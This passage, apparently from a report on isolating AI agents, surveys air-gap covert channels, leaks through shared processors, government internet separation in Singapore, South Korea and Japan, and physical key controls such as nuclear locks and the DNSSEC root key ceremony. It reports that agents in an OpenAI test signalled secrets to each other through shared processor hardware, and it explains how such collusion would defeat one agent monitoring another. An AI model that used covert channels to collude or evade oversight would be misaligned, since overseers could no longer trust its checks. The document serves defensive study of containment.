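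These numbers come from favourable conditions, because the researchers controlled both the transmitter and the receiver. The top speed also may not be achievable at the longest range. According to Guri, cameras can pick up indicator lights from tens or hundreds of metres away, but an ordinary camera takes 30 or 60 pictures a second, so it cannot follow thousands of flashes a second.

At 1,000 bits per second, a rate between the radio and light results, sending a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second. Sending one terabyte, which is eight trillion bits, would take about 250 years. A channel ten times faster would still need about 25 years.

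The emissions of an isolated machine threaten short secrets, such as keys, passwords or the answer to a yes-or-no question, but not a large model's weights. However, if a thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a stolen backup, a quarter of a second of emissions is enough to leak the key that decrypts them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) reaches a similar view of different channels, the slow leaks that could still pass through an AI cluster's data links while a device monitors them. The paper considers it probably futile to try to block every last bit. It sees the remaining danger as secret computation rather than bulk theft, because a cluster could work in secret for a month and signal only the result, which might be a single number. It proposes checking separately how much computing the cluster is doing.

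Short range limits these signals at least as much as low speed. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI*, Noam Brown of OpenAI said in September 2026 that even air-gapped computers can communicate if a sufficiently capable and determined model is involved, and cited academic work on neighbouring machines with temperature sensors. The experiments are real, but the computers were 40 centimetres apart and the data rate was eight bits an hour. At that rate, the word "yes" in ordinary text would take three hours to send.

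### Has anyone used one?

No publicly documented attack has used such a channel, according to ESET's review of air-gap malware. WeLiveSecurity reported alleged sightings, but nobody had confirmed one in peer-reviewed work. The best-known allegation dates from 2013, when the security researcher Dragos Ruiu described malware, nicknamed BadBIOS, that supposedly passed data between laptops by ultrasound. *Soft Tempest* offers even weaker evidence, mentioning speculation that a virus had transmitted secrets by radio in at least one espionage case.

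The closest publicly known example is Cottonmouth, a product in an NSA catalogue that leaked in 2013. It was a USB plug with a hidden radio for communicating with software on isolated computers. Someone had to plant it, but a radio transmits much better than a video cable.

The lack of cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Security companies discover much malware through reports that their products send automatically, and WeLiveSecurity points out that isolated computers send none. A spy agency with a working channel would also keep it secret.

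Still, attackers have good reason not to bother with these signals, because USB drives carry far more data. An employee who carries out a 64-gigabyte drive once a week can move an average of about 850,000 bits per second, more than twice the fastest rate in the table. Park, Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks*, write that studies have shown separated networks are no longer effective at keeping data safe. Laboratory demonstrations don't support so strong a conclusion.

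### Defences and their limits

Guri lists further defences for sites that have already secured their USB ports, and most have an obvious drawback. Removing a computer's speakers prevents them from being used to send ultrasound, but the computer can no longer play sound, and its fans and disk drives still make noise. Sensors that detect unusual emissions raise many false alarms because every other computer and screen in the building also produces emissions. Software that monitors the isolated machine for suspicious behaviour is unreliable if the malware has enough privileges to bypass it. A metal enclosure blocks radio but not low-frequency magnetic fields, which researchers have detected with sensors placed near shielded computers.

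Keeping receivers away is cheaper and protects against more kinds of signal at once. A summary in *VisiSploit* (2016) gives ranges of roughly 5 to 10 metres for radio and about 15 metres for sound. A locked room with no windows, no phones and no computers from another network defeats most of the published demonstrations, even if the isolated machine is transmitting. A site that cannot control the neighbouring rooms may still need shielding against radio signals.

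### Why sharing a processor is worse

Distance offers no protection when the sender and receiver are on the same chip. In the Amazon experiment, the channel between the two virtual machines was fast enough to carry an ordinary encrypted login session, and the researchers promised to stream video over it. The hard part was getting both virtual machines onto one physical computer, but The Register cites a 2015 study that found this was possible at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

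TecnoAndroid reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had done something similar. To test the environment where it trains models offline, OpenAI had asked agents on separate virtual machines to exchange secrets, and they managed to signal to each other through the processor hardware they shared. The agents were following instructions, so this is evidence of what they can do, but only weak evidence of what they would try unprompted. The data also moved only from one virtual machine to another, and the second machine would have needed its own way to send it to the outside world.

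Even so, a channel between agents matters when safety depends on their not cooperating. For example, a laboratory might have one agent check another's work, but the check is worthless if the two can secretly agree on their answers. OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring to check for models that try to collaborate, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It also continually has its strongest models try to communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

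Shared chips can also leak information when no program is deliberately sending it. Researchers at North Carolina State University showed on an Intel server processor that a program with no special permissions could tell whether an AI model had trained on a particular piece of data, by observing how the chip's AI circuits powered up and down. ITPro's *Researchers sound alarm over AI hardware vulnerabilities that expose training data* reports their warning that a hardware fix could take years, and that a stopgap in the operating system would slow the system and use more energy.

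Giving an agent its own machine prevents leaks through a shared chip, including any that nobody has discovered. If the machine also has no network link, only the slower channels in the table remain, and a wall or a few metres of distance can mostly block those. Renting a "dedicated" cloud server is only a partial substitute, because two agents belonging to the same customer may still share the hardware, as OpenAI's did, even though other customers are kept off it. Each agent, or each group of agents allowed to communicate with one another, needs a separate machine.

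Giving each agent its own server is expensive, since an agent that spends most of its time waiting for web pages to load would leave the server nearly idle. Hardware that reduces sharing within a machine can lower the cost. A virtual machine is probably enough for routine work in which the agent has no access to secrets. The case for separate machines is strongest when an agent handles keys, when a laboratory is testing whether a model can break out, or when one agent is meant to supervise another.

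## Governments that cut office computers off from the internet

Separate machines also have drawbacks when the users are people. Singapore, South Korea and Japan have each cut large numbers of office computers off from the internet, so that staff did their ordinary work on one network and browsed the web on another. All three governments have since restored some access. Their policies show how separation affects office work, although most of the evidence comes from officials' statements and very little from measurement.

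### Singapore's second laptop

In June 2016 Singapore announced that it would disconnect public servants' work computers from the web. Tenable's *Singapore Unplugs* reports that David Koh, who ran the country's Cyber Security Agency, said more than 16 attacks had got past the government's network perimeter in the previous year. Koh expected the change to stop attackers from using the web to plant malware and send out stolen information. In remarks reprinted in *PM Lee Hsien Loong* (2016), Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong predicted that the change would slow down daily work and recalled objecting to the security staff that it was "such a nuisance to work".

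Work computers could no longer open web pages but kept their email, which the government scanned in both directions. Because messages still crossed automatically, this was not a strict air gap. GovInsider's *No, internet isn't blocked, says Singapore Government* explains that officials who needed the web could request a second device with no access to government email or citizens' data. Others used their own phones and tablets.

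The usual figure for the size of the programme, 100,000 computers, came from the newspaper The Straits Times. Liang (2016), reporting for the Associated Press, noted that the authorities had given no further details and that the government was believed to have about 120,000 employees. The Straits Times' *Most S'pore public servants will have secure Internet access* (2020) later gave a more precise headcount of 146,000 public servants, 20,000 of whom were not under separation. The other 126,000 were, but the number of separated computers may have been different.

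The government's deadline was June 2017. GovTech, the government's technology agency, says in *Our Journey* that the work finished a month early, which matches the May 2017 date that Fortune (2016) had reported.

Almost a year later, several civil servants described their routines in Rice Media's *What is Life at Work Without the Internet?*. One of them, called Jack in the article, had to walk to another workstation at least a few times a day to open attachments from outside companies. His department had two internet terminals for 20 people. Staff who found an email address online had to retype it by hand or email it to themselves. Some searched on their own phones, occasionally paying extra for data, because it was quicker than waiting for a shared laptop. These examples show how staff lost time, but a handful of interviews can't show how common the problems were.

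### The hospitals and the return of the browser

Singapore's public hospitals were still connected to the internet in 2018, when attackers stole the data of 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, a group of public hospitals and clinics. The Ministry of Health writes in *Cyberattack on SingHealth's IT System* that it found further malicious activity after tightening its defences, and decided on 19 July to separate SingHealth's computers from the web. The other two public hospital groups had done the same by 23 July, according to the ministry's *Temporary Internet Surfing Separation Implemented At All Public Healthcare Clusters* (2018).

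SHINE's *Singapore disconnects health care computers from the Internet after cyber attack* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Teo Chee Hean said earlier separation would have disrupted the attack. This is plausible, because the hospitals' IT agency responded to the breach by blocking connections to servers it suspected of controlling the malware, and a computer without web access has more trouble reaching such servers. But the official inquiry found poorly secured servers, weak passwords, known flaws that nobody had properly fixed, and IT staff who missed chances to stop the attack. Correcting some of those failings might have been enough to stop it, even without separation.

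The health minister, Gan Kim Yong, told parliament about the side effects six months later, in the *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack* (2019). Separation had caused difficulties in emergency care, appointment booking, and the systems that help doctors choose prescriptions and treatments. It had also delayed frontline patient management and office work, and affected research and teaching. Gan gave no figures for the delays.

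The clearest example was video consultations for suspected strokes. Doctors at some hospitals without their own neurologists used them to consult the National Neuroscience Institute. Separation interfered with the video software, which ran over the internet, so the health service had to provide a dedicated leased line. A stroke patient may need a diagnosis within minutes or hours, so this disruption was much more serious than having to walk to another desk to open an attachment.

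Gan proposed three levels of access. Staff whose jobs did not require the internet would have no access, and most of the others would use a separate device. Clinicians who urgently had to compare online references with a patient's record, for example to identify an obscure toxin, might get a "virtual browser" on their work computers. A server opens the web page and sends the clinician's computer only an image of it. Gan compared this to a decontamination room where somebody opens a letter, photographs it and sends the recipient only the picture. A pilot was to begin in early 2019 with users including pharmacists and emergency doctors.

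The hospitals adopted the virtual browser. Their computers stayed cut off from the internet except through that browser and in certain wireless zones, according to OpenGov Asia. The contractor NCS says it has since helped replace the browser with a faster product.

The rest of the public service got similar technology on 2 November 2020. Of the 126,000 people whose work computers had been cut off from the internet, 108,000 moved to remote browsing on their work laptops, and 18,000 who handled classified information kept a separate device. Some inconvenience remained because users could upload files only to approved websites. In *Secure Internet Surfing*, GovTech calls the old arrangement a "last-resort measure" that had "impeded productivity", and says no mature alternative existed in 2016.

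Remote browsing is logical isolation, which means that software keeps the laptop separate from the internet. A flaw in the browsing server, or in the software that passes images to the laptop, could let an attack through, and Gan acknowledged that the method would not remove all risk. Singapore accepted this weaker barrier for about 86% of the people whose office computers it had cut off from the internet.

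### South Korea's rules meet generative AI

South Korea's public bodies kept networks with sensitive data apart from the internet under a policy of the National Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency. Financial firms have had to do the same since September 2013, The Korea Times (2024) reports. That rule came about six months after a cyberattack wiped computers at several South Korean banks and broadcasters. It is based on Article 15 of the supervisory regulations on electronic finance, which requires firms to separate internal business systems from outside networks, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

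Another legal summary, Chambers' *FSC Unveils Network Separation Improvement Roadmap*, says separation has protected customers' information and trade secrets but gives no figures. It also reports a growing view that the rule was outdated, excessive and unique to South Korea. Singapore and Japan already had separation policies, so the general practice was not unique to South Korea, but their policies covered public bodies rather than private banks.

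The Financial Services Commission (FSC), which regulates the industry, accepted much of the criticism. In *FSC Introduces Roadmap to Make Improvements to Network Separation in Financial Industry* (August 2024), it said the rule caused inefficiency and hindered research. Suppliers were moving their software to the cloud, where it runs on the supplier's servers and staff reach it over the internet. Most generative AI services worked the same way, so a bank that obeyed the rule could not use them. A bank could instead install a model inside the isolated network, but that has its own drawbacks. The announcement did not estimate how many staff or machines the rule covered, or how much staff time it took up.

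The FSC decided to make exceptions before rewriting the rule. Firms could apply to a "regulatory sandbox", which exempts approved companies from a regulation and is unrelated to the sandboxes that confine software. To use generative AI, a firm first had to prepare security measures, which the authorities would inspect. Firms could already use cloud software for some office functions, such as managing documents and personnel. The FSC proposed to extend this to security and customer relations, and to relax physical separation for research and development that used pseudonymised data. Eventually, it wanted firms to design their own protections and face heavier penalties if those failed.

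A general overhaul followed in February 2025. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe it as a shift from detailed rules to principles. In January 2026 the FSC published draft amendments on the use of cloud software.

In May 2026 the FSC relaxed the rule again, this time to improve security. The rule had been keeping out AI and cloud software that financial firms could use to defend their systems, and firms could now apply to use it in three rounds. The first round covered up to ten institutions and the second was to add another 10 to 20, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Authorities Permit Use of AI and SaaS for Security Purposes*. A headline on the same page links the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws. The FSC announced the second round on 3 September, according to Digital Policy Alert.

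These exemptions are temporary, and separation remains the default for financial firms. The authorities are considering lifting the requirement completely for institutions with outstanding security and AI capabilities, which would let them use AI for work such as credit screening and asset management.

Government bodies are moving to a different scheme, the National Network Security Framework (N2SF). The intelligence service released version 1.0 of the N2SF guideline in September 2025, according to Digital Today. An agency sorts its information into classified, sensitive and open, and protects each class differently. It can put a press release on an internet-connected system and keep a secret report isolated, whereas the old policy might have kept both behind the same barrier.

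The change has also given officials access to AI services. In *The Evolution of Security*, Paek describes a demonstration of access to generative AI through remote browser isolation, the general approach Singapore adopted. Paek considers this approach more convenient than the older virtual desktops, in which a user operates a second computer through a window on the first.

Kim (2026) reports in *Igloo Corporation Targets Public Security Market* that new national guidelines built around N2SF took effect on 1 May 2026. The guidelines call for agencies to spend at least 15% of their IT budgets on security and assign at least 10% of their IT staff to it, according to Digital Today.

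Adoption is still at an early stage. SBS Star's *Public Sector Network Security Paradigm Shifts* (2026) reports that in June the Korea Internet & Security Agency chose six consortia of public bodies and security firms for a project to support it. Kang Bong-ho, an executive at the software company FasooAI, told Digital Today that N2SF is not mandatory and that open information might exceed 80% of the total at agencies that serve the public. That figure is an expectation from someone whose company sells to this market, but it suggests that the old policy may have kept a lot of harmless material off the internet.

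### Japan's three layers

In 2015 malware infected a staff computer at the Japan Pension Service, and about 1.25 million records leaked. Takeuchi (2019) lists the leak among the country's major incidents in *重要インフラを中心としたサイバーセキュリティ政策*, a government presentation on cybersecurity policy. That December the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications asked every local government to divide its network into three. All of them had done so by July 2017, with help from a subsidy, according to the ministry's timeline in *自治体情報セキュリティ対策の見直しのポイント* (2020), a summary of its later review.

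The innermost layer holds resident, tax and welfare records, which officials look up by national identity number. Its terminals require two forms of identification and block users from copying data out. The middle layer holds personnel, finance and document systems and connects to LGWAN, a private network that links local governments. The outer layer handles websites and internet email. Files from the internet must be made safe before they enter the middle layer, for instance by extracting only the text or turning a document into an image. Each prefecture also put its municipalities' internet connections behind a shared, monitored gateway.

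The ministry reviewed the scheme in May 2020, in *自治体情報セキュリティ対策の見直しについて*. It reported a large fall in security incidents but gave no counts. It acknowledged complaints about the extra steps staff needed to fetch an email attachment or bring data into the innermost layer. Working from home and using cloud services were also difficult. The review covered a leak that network separation could not have prevented, in which somebody stole hard disks that Kanagawa Prefecture had returned at the end of a lease.

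The ministry kept the innermost layer separate, with narrow exceptions for approved services such as online tax filing. For the other two it now offers several arrangements:

| Model | Where staff's main computers sit | Cloud access from those computers |
|---|---|---|
| α | Middle layer | None directly |
| α′ | Middle layer | Direct links to approved services only |
| β | Outer layer | Yes |
| β′ | Outer layer, with important systems such as finance and documents | Yes |

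The β models came first, in December 2020. A local government that wants to use one has to monitor its computers for suspicious behaviour, control access to each type of information, prepare an emergency response and train its staff.

Most local governments have stayed on α. *地方公共団体情報セキュリティポリシーに関するガイドラインの改定方針* (2024), the ministry's plan for revising its security guideline, reports the results of its survey of 1,730 local governments as of April 2023. About 30% of prefectures and 40% of the largest cities had adopted β′, but over 90% of ordinary municipalities still used α. Many of the larger bodies on α had considered moving but had not done so. They cited the cost of buying and maintaining new equipment, the extra work of running it, and greater exposure to attack. Some lacked the skilled staff to manage the move, and smaller ones said they couldn't cope with the outside audits.

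A town that reconnects its office computers to the internet has to pay for monitoring that the separation had made less necessary, so staying separated may be cheaper for a small town, even if it wastes staff time. Mie Prefecture, with about 23,000 staff, moved all its work computers and systems to an internet-connected network in one go and expected faster work and quicker replies to residents. The move required people with networking expertise, new security software on each machine and a more powerful gateway.

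The α′ model is a compromise for places that cannot do this. The ministry set it out in 2024 and published the revised guideline that October, according to Trend Micro's *総務省「地方公共団体における情報セキュリティポリシーに関するガイドライン」とは?* (2024). Its most limited form lets computers in the middle layer connect out only to check software licences and fetch virus definitions. Broader versions allow video meetings and, with more safeguards, file exchange.

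### What separation cost the offices

Lost staff time is the most common complaint, but nobody in these accounts measured it. If, for illustration, separation took ten minutes a day from each of Singapore's 126,000 affected public servants, the total would be 21,000 hours a day, equal to the work of 2,625 people on eight-hour shifts. At two minutes each, it would equal the work of 525 people. The true figure could be higher or lower, and some staff who rarely needed the web may have lost no time.

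South Korean regulators worried more about work that never got done than about the minutes employees lost. A survey of working hours could measure the time an employee spends walking across the room for an attachment, but not the loss to a bank that never builds a fraud detector because its researchers can't reach the necessary tools.

The expense of duplicate equipment is easier to measure, but the governments' accounts contain no total. Sharing equipment reduces the expense but makes staff wait. Jack's department needed only two internet terminals, but 20 people had to queue for them. Virtual desktops and remote browsers avoid the need for a second machine on every desk, but they require servers and licences and provide a weaker barrier.

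The evidence on slower updates is indirect. Japan's ministry designed an exception for virus definitions, presumably because fetching them through the old arrangement had not been easy. South Korea's 2026 exemptions cover security tools that firms could not otherwise reach. Neither government reported how long updates had been delayed or whether an attacker had exploited the delay.

Staff worked around the separation with the devices available to them. In Singapore they used personal phones, which the policy allowed. This kept web pages off government computers, but the phones could still reveal what officials were searching for, and the government had less control over those devices. In Japan staff moved files between network layers on USB drives, which can carry malware across the gap. In January 2026 the ministry was still studying ways to transfer data without USB drives, according to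 *今年度のセキュリティポリシーガイドラインの改定内容について* (2026), an outline of that year's changes to its security policy guideline.

### Why nobody can say how well it worked

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency wrote in its *Press Statement on the Government Lifting the Pause on New ICT Systems* that cutting office computers off from the internet had removed unnecessary connections to outside networks. This is almost true by definition, and it doesn't show how many attacks failed as a result.

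Japan's claim is more substantial. The ministry reported in its 2020 review that malware infections fell sharply after the shared gateways began operating in fiscal 2017. But local governments finished separating their networks in the same year, so the fall could have come from the separation, the monitoring at the gateways or both. The ministry also credited greater awareness of security and closer cooperation between prefectures and municipalities. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the policy followed an unusually bad incident.

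To measure the effect of separation alone, the ministry would have needed similar local governments that got the gateways but kept their networks undivided, and there were none because all of them had to comply by the same date. Comparing governments that later chose α with those that chose β′ is a poor substitute. Large, well-staffed governments were more likely to choose β′ and had to add other protections when they did, so a difference in infection rates might come from size, staffing or the added protections instead of the network design.

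Singapore disconnected a selected group of officials first and the rest over about a year. If it had chosen the order of departments at random, it could have compared infections and the time taken for routine tasks in offices with and without web access. GovTech's accounts of the programme don't mention such a comparison.

Teo's 2018 comparison of the disconnected civil service with the connected hospitals relies on a single major breach. The hospitals also differed from the civil service in their data, staff and weaknesses. The breach does not show how many smaller attacks separation had stopped elsewhere.

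In its *Annual Report 2020/2021*, GovTech reported survey results showing that public officers' satisfaction with government digital services rose by eight percentage points to 79% in the year remote browsing was introduced. Officers also got other new digital tools that year, and many people began working from home because of the pandemic, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to remote browsing.

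The officials' admissions of lost productivity deserve more weight than their claims of success, but some admissions deserve more weight than others. GovTech was promoting a replacement when it criticised the old system, and the FSC was arguing for reform. Gan was defending separation as necessary but still told parliament that it had interfered with consultations for stroke patients, so that admission deserves the most weight.

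## Physical keys, switches and shared custody

Cutting an office off from the internet slows down nearly everything its staff do online, including many harmless tasks. A narrower approach leaves the system connected but requires a physical authority token for the few actions that matter most. The token is a key, card, switch or other device that a person must hold or operate before the system will perform the action. Software cannot turn a metal key in a lock, but it can sometimes still bring about what the key is meant to prevent.

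### When a key really stops software

A drawbridge might have a key switch on the operator's panel. In one design, the motor's power cable runs through the switch, so removing the key breaks the circuit and no computer command can move the bridge. In another design, the switch sends a signal to a computer, and a program checks the signal before starting the motor. The two panels look identical, but in the second design, anyone who can change the program can remove the check and open the bridge without the key.

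A useful test is to assume that hostile software already controls every computer in the system, and ask whether the action can still happen. The bridge with the switch in its power cable passes, as long as no other cable feeds the motor and the key is out. If the operator leaves the key turned, the computers control the bridge as if there were no key.

A smart card holds a cryptographic key and uses it to sign requests, and another machine rejects any request without a valid signature. Software can't forge the signature, but a program checks it, so the machine running that program has to be out of the attacker's reach.

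A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that uses cryptographic keys without revealing them. An intruder who takes over the server attached to an HSM cannot copy the key, but if the HSM is unlocked and accepts requests from that server, the intruder can make it sign anything its rules permit. An HSM left running unattended therefore protects much better against theft of the key than against misuse of it.

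Even a well-designed token shows only that somebody operated it, not that they understood what they were approving. This is a particular problem for the security keys and approval prompts that people use with AI agents.

### Nuclear weapons

Around 1960, American inspectors visited airfields in West Germany and Turkey where allied aircraft loaded with US nuclear bombs stood ready to take off. The pilots were German or Turkish, and the only visible American control was a young sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German airfield said, when asked, that he would shoot any pilot who took off without permission, and the physicist Harold Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

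In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for the US nuclear weapons in Europe. A PAL is a coded lock on the weapon, meant to stop anyone who has the weapon but not the code, such as a thief or an ally acting alone. The earliest control devices were mechanical combination locks. Some later PALs disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. Designers soon realised that a thief could bypass the lock, so they moved it deep inside the weapon and designed the weapon to become unusable if tampered with.

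A PAL does not stop a person who legitimately has the code. The two-person rule covers this case by requiring at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, each able to recognise a wrong step by the other. Launch crews worked on the same principle. According to Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, the Titan II missile would not launch unless two keys were turned at the same time, and the switches were too far apart for one person to operate both. Stealing a colleague's key was therefore not enough for one person to launch the missile. Two people could still break the rules if they agreed to, or if one forced the other.

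People with the right knowledge can also defeat a lock. A US Department of Defense directive bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access, which covers ways of defeating a weapon's controls, from serving on two-person teams that could reach a weapon.

All these measures make unauthorised use of a weapon harder, and most also make authorised use harder. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires a weapon always to detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never to do so otherwise. A forgotten code or a jammed switch would prevent an authorised detonation, and a missing lock could allow an unauthorised one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in the early 1960s that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. The department's manual *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) is less absolute than "never", defining use control as measures that allow authorised use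 and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use.

The best-known story about this tension comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer. According to O'Donnell, Blair wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the launch codes at every Minuteman silo to eight zeroes to save time in a war. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, anybody who knew about the zeroes could open the locks.

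The US Navy did not fit permissive action links (PALs) to its submarines' missiles. A submerged submarine can't always receive messages, so its crew might never get the code, and thieves are unlikely to board a submarine. The Navy relied instead on several keys and a procedure involving most of the crew, and later added a coded control.

US planners still measure the "always" side. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes a military instruction that quantifies the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step needed to commit a weapon. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, warns of the opposite danger, that states increase the risk of unintended escalation when they let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis.

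The Joint Chiefs' argument was too pessimistic in one respect. The US military eventually accepted PALs partly because it could deploy locked weapons in more places. In a crisis, commanders could keep control over the weapons' use while spreading them out so that an enemy couldn't destroy or capture them all at once. A lock on one dangerous action can make it safe to relax other restrictions, which is also the main attraction of tokens for AI agents.

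### A key left in the wrong position

Refineries and chemical plants have safety controllers that shut a process down when, for example, pressure gets dangerously high. Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers have a key switch on the front panel, and according to CyberArk's *Anatomy of the Triton Malware Attack*, they accept new software only when the key is in the "program" position. Otherwise, remote attackers have to wait for somebody at the plant to turn the key, or find an accomplice who will.

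In 2017, attackers reached the Triconex controllers at an industrial site that the security firm Dragos placed in the Middle East. They gained remote access to an engineering workstation and installed malware disguised as a program for reviewing logs (Kaspersky ICS CERT, 2017). The malware, which researchers named TRITON, tried to reprogram the controllers. Some of them went into a fail-safe state and shut the plant down. Investigators at the security firm FireEye believed the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident.

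The key had been in "program" during the attack, according to a Dragos report cited in Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. Schneider gave the same account in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, where the company's Andrew Kling blamed "a series of missteps" by the customer. Schneider had an obvious interest in blaming the customer, but Dragos, which hadn't made the controllers, reported the same key position. The safety system was also reachable through a zone linked to the plant's business network. In January 2018, Schneider disclosed that the attackers had also used a previously unknown flaw in its own product, according to Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*.

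The attackers didn't have to defeat the key, because someone at the plant had left it in "program". This setting is convenient because an engineer can change the controller's software from a desk instead of walking to the cabinet. Schneider advised turning the key back after every change, removing it and locking it away. A plant could also sound an alarm whenever the key stays in "program" for more than an hour. A key that springs back when released would be stricter, but an engineer might tape it in place during a long download.

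The Triconex key switch also relies on software to enforce its setting. According to CyberArk, the controller's firmware accepts or rejects new software depending on the key's position. Malware that altered this firmware might remove the check, and turning the key back would then have no effect. Operators who find the key in the wrong position after an intrusion should therefore check the controller's software as well.

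*TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019) confirmed that the same attackers had broken into another critical infrastructure site.

### The internet's root key

Most computers on the internet rely on the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. The original system had little protection against forged answers, so engineers added DNSSEC, in which each level signs the keys of the level below. The chain of signatures starts with the root key signing key (KSK). Somebody who could secretly use this key and also intercept people's traffic could send them forged addresses that passed every check.

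The KSK belongs to ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, and its IANA staff look after it. The KSK signs a set of working keys, which are used for daily signing. ICANN therefore needs the KSK only about four times a year, which makes such an inconvenient procedure practical.

Each use takes place at a key ceremony in El Segundo, California, or Culpeper, Virginia. Based on IANA's policies and The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020), a typical ceremony runs as follows:

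1. The participants pass through several layers of security, including fingerprint and retinal scanners. The staff member in charge, the ceremony administrator, cannot enter the ceremony room without a witness.
2. Staff open two safes. One contains the HSM that stores the KSK, and the other contains safe deposit boxes.
3. Crypto officers, trusted members of the internet community who don't work for ICANN, open their boxes. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) requires two keys for each box, one from the officer and one from the administrator. The boxes contain smart cards.
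4. At least three of the site's seven officers put their cards into the HSM, one after another, to unlock it.
5. The participants check that the file of working keys is the one they expected, and the HSM signs three months' worth.
6. The officers stay until the HSM is locked again. Staff then seal the equipment in tamper-evident bags and return it to the safes.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) confirms the minimum of three officers out of seven. It also sets the PIN for every smart card to 11223344. The scheme doesn't depend on keeping the PIN secret, because an outsider who reads it in the policy still needs a card, and the cards are in locked boxes inside a guarded building.

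IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) also requires at least 10 metres between the equipment and any unmonitored public area, which helps protect against stray signals. The doors must lock if the power fails. This keeps things as they are, whereas a refinery's safety controller stops the process when there is doubt. In both cases, the designers decide in advance which kind of failure to accept.

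A script lists every step of the ceremony. An auditor follows it, anyone can watch a live video, and IANA publishes the recordings and the software. The participants may depart from the script if somebody witnesses and records the change, and they often do. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, a crypto officer who had served for two years says the 57th ceremony, in 2025, was the first in that time to follow the script exactly.

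This open design mainly guards against undetected access, as Kim Davies, who runs IANA, explained in *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020), because ICANN can replace the key if it knows about a break-in. Nuclear controls can't work this way, since detecting an unauthorised explosion doesn't undo it. Evidence of tampering is enough when people can reverse the harm in time, but safeguards against irreversible harm have to block the action itself.

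### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff in El Segundo were replacing the locks inside a safe when its bolt failed to move, even though they had dialled the correct combination. A locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling through the lock, which set off some of its defences against burglars. The staff worried that the crypto officers would have to fly home before the safe was open. The ceremony took place four days late, the first delay in ten years according to The Register.

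The delay did no harm, because the ceremony was to sign keys for April to June and there were more than six weeks to spare. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) also noted that the fault didn't endanger the contents of the safe. The lock had failed in a way that kept people out. A system that needed its key within the hour could not have tolerated the delay, however secure the safe was.

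The pandemic was a greater threat. The next ceremony was due in Virginia on 23 April 2020, and most of the officers could not travel. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) warned that without a successful ceremony, DNSSEC checks would begin to fail in July. The board approved a ladder of four options:

- hold the ceremony as planned;
- hold it with US-based officers only;
- hold it with a few staff from Los Angeles;
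- stop signing the root altogether, which would require persuading network operators everywhere to turn off their checks.

ICANN chose the Los Angeles option and moved the ceremony to El Segundo. Four officers mailed their deposit-box keys to four staff members in tamper-evident bags, then watched by video and could interrupt. Only seven people were in the building, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. The group signed nine months of keys instead of three so nobody would have to meet again that year. Staff had to store the additional signatures safely until they were needed, which created a new risk.

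The staff could have gone ahead without the officers' keys. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows them to drill open the deposit boxes on camera if the officers are unavailable and time is short. ICANN's minutes confirm that the designers deliberately allowed for staff-only ceremonies in an emergency. The three-of-seven rule therefore depends partly on physical barriers and partly on procedure. A remote hacker still can't get past it, but a large enough group of insiders could, though they would leave behind drilled boxes and hours of missing or incriminating video.

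This back door kept DNSSEC working in 2020 and is reasonable for a key that ICANN can replace, but it would be much harder to defend for a nuclear weapon. Anyone assessing a token should ask what happens when the keyholders don't turn up, because the emergency procedure is usually the easiest way around the token.

### Changing the key

Keys need replacing periodically in case somebody has copied one undetected. Under its policy, IANA expects to use a key-signing key (KSK) for about five years, but the one that came into use in October 2018 served for eight. ICANN attributes the delay to the pandemic and to a later change of hardware security modules (HSMs), which required generating another new key.

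The new key, KSK-2024, first appeared in the DNS on 11 January 2025. Resolvers, the servers that look up addresses for users, had to detect it there for 30 days before trusting it automatically. The wait is also a safeguard because, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out, an impostor would have to stay in control for more than a month to make resolvers accept a false key.

KSK-2024 took over on 11 October 2026. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone as planned and that it was investigating reports of a few affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes isolated failures. An administrator reported undelivered email on servers running older versions of Ubuntu, and the owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained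 only the old key.

ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules that key's deletion for 29 April 2027 and the next key's creation for the following day. The people in the ceremony room can control who uses a key, but replacing it also depends on millions of devices outside the room.

### The arithmetic of shared keys

M-of-N control is a rule that any M of N keyholders must take part before an action can happen. Suppose that each holder has the same probability p of being in some state, such as being compromised or being available, independently of the others. The probability that at least M of them are in that state is the sum

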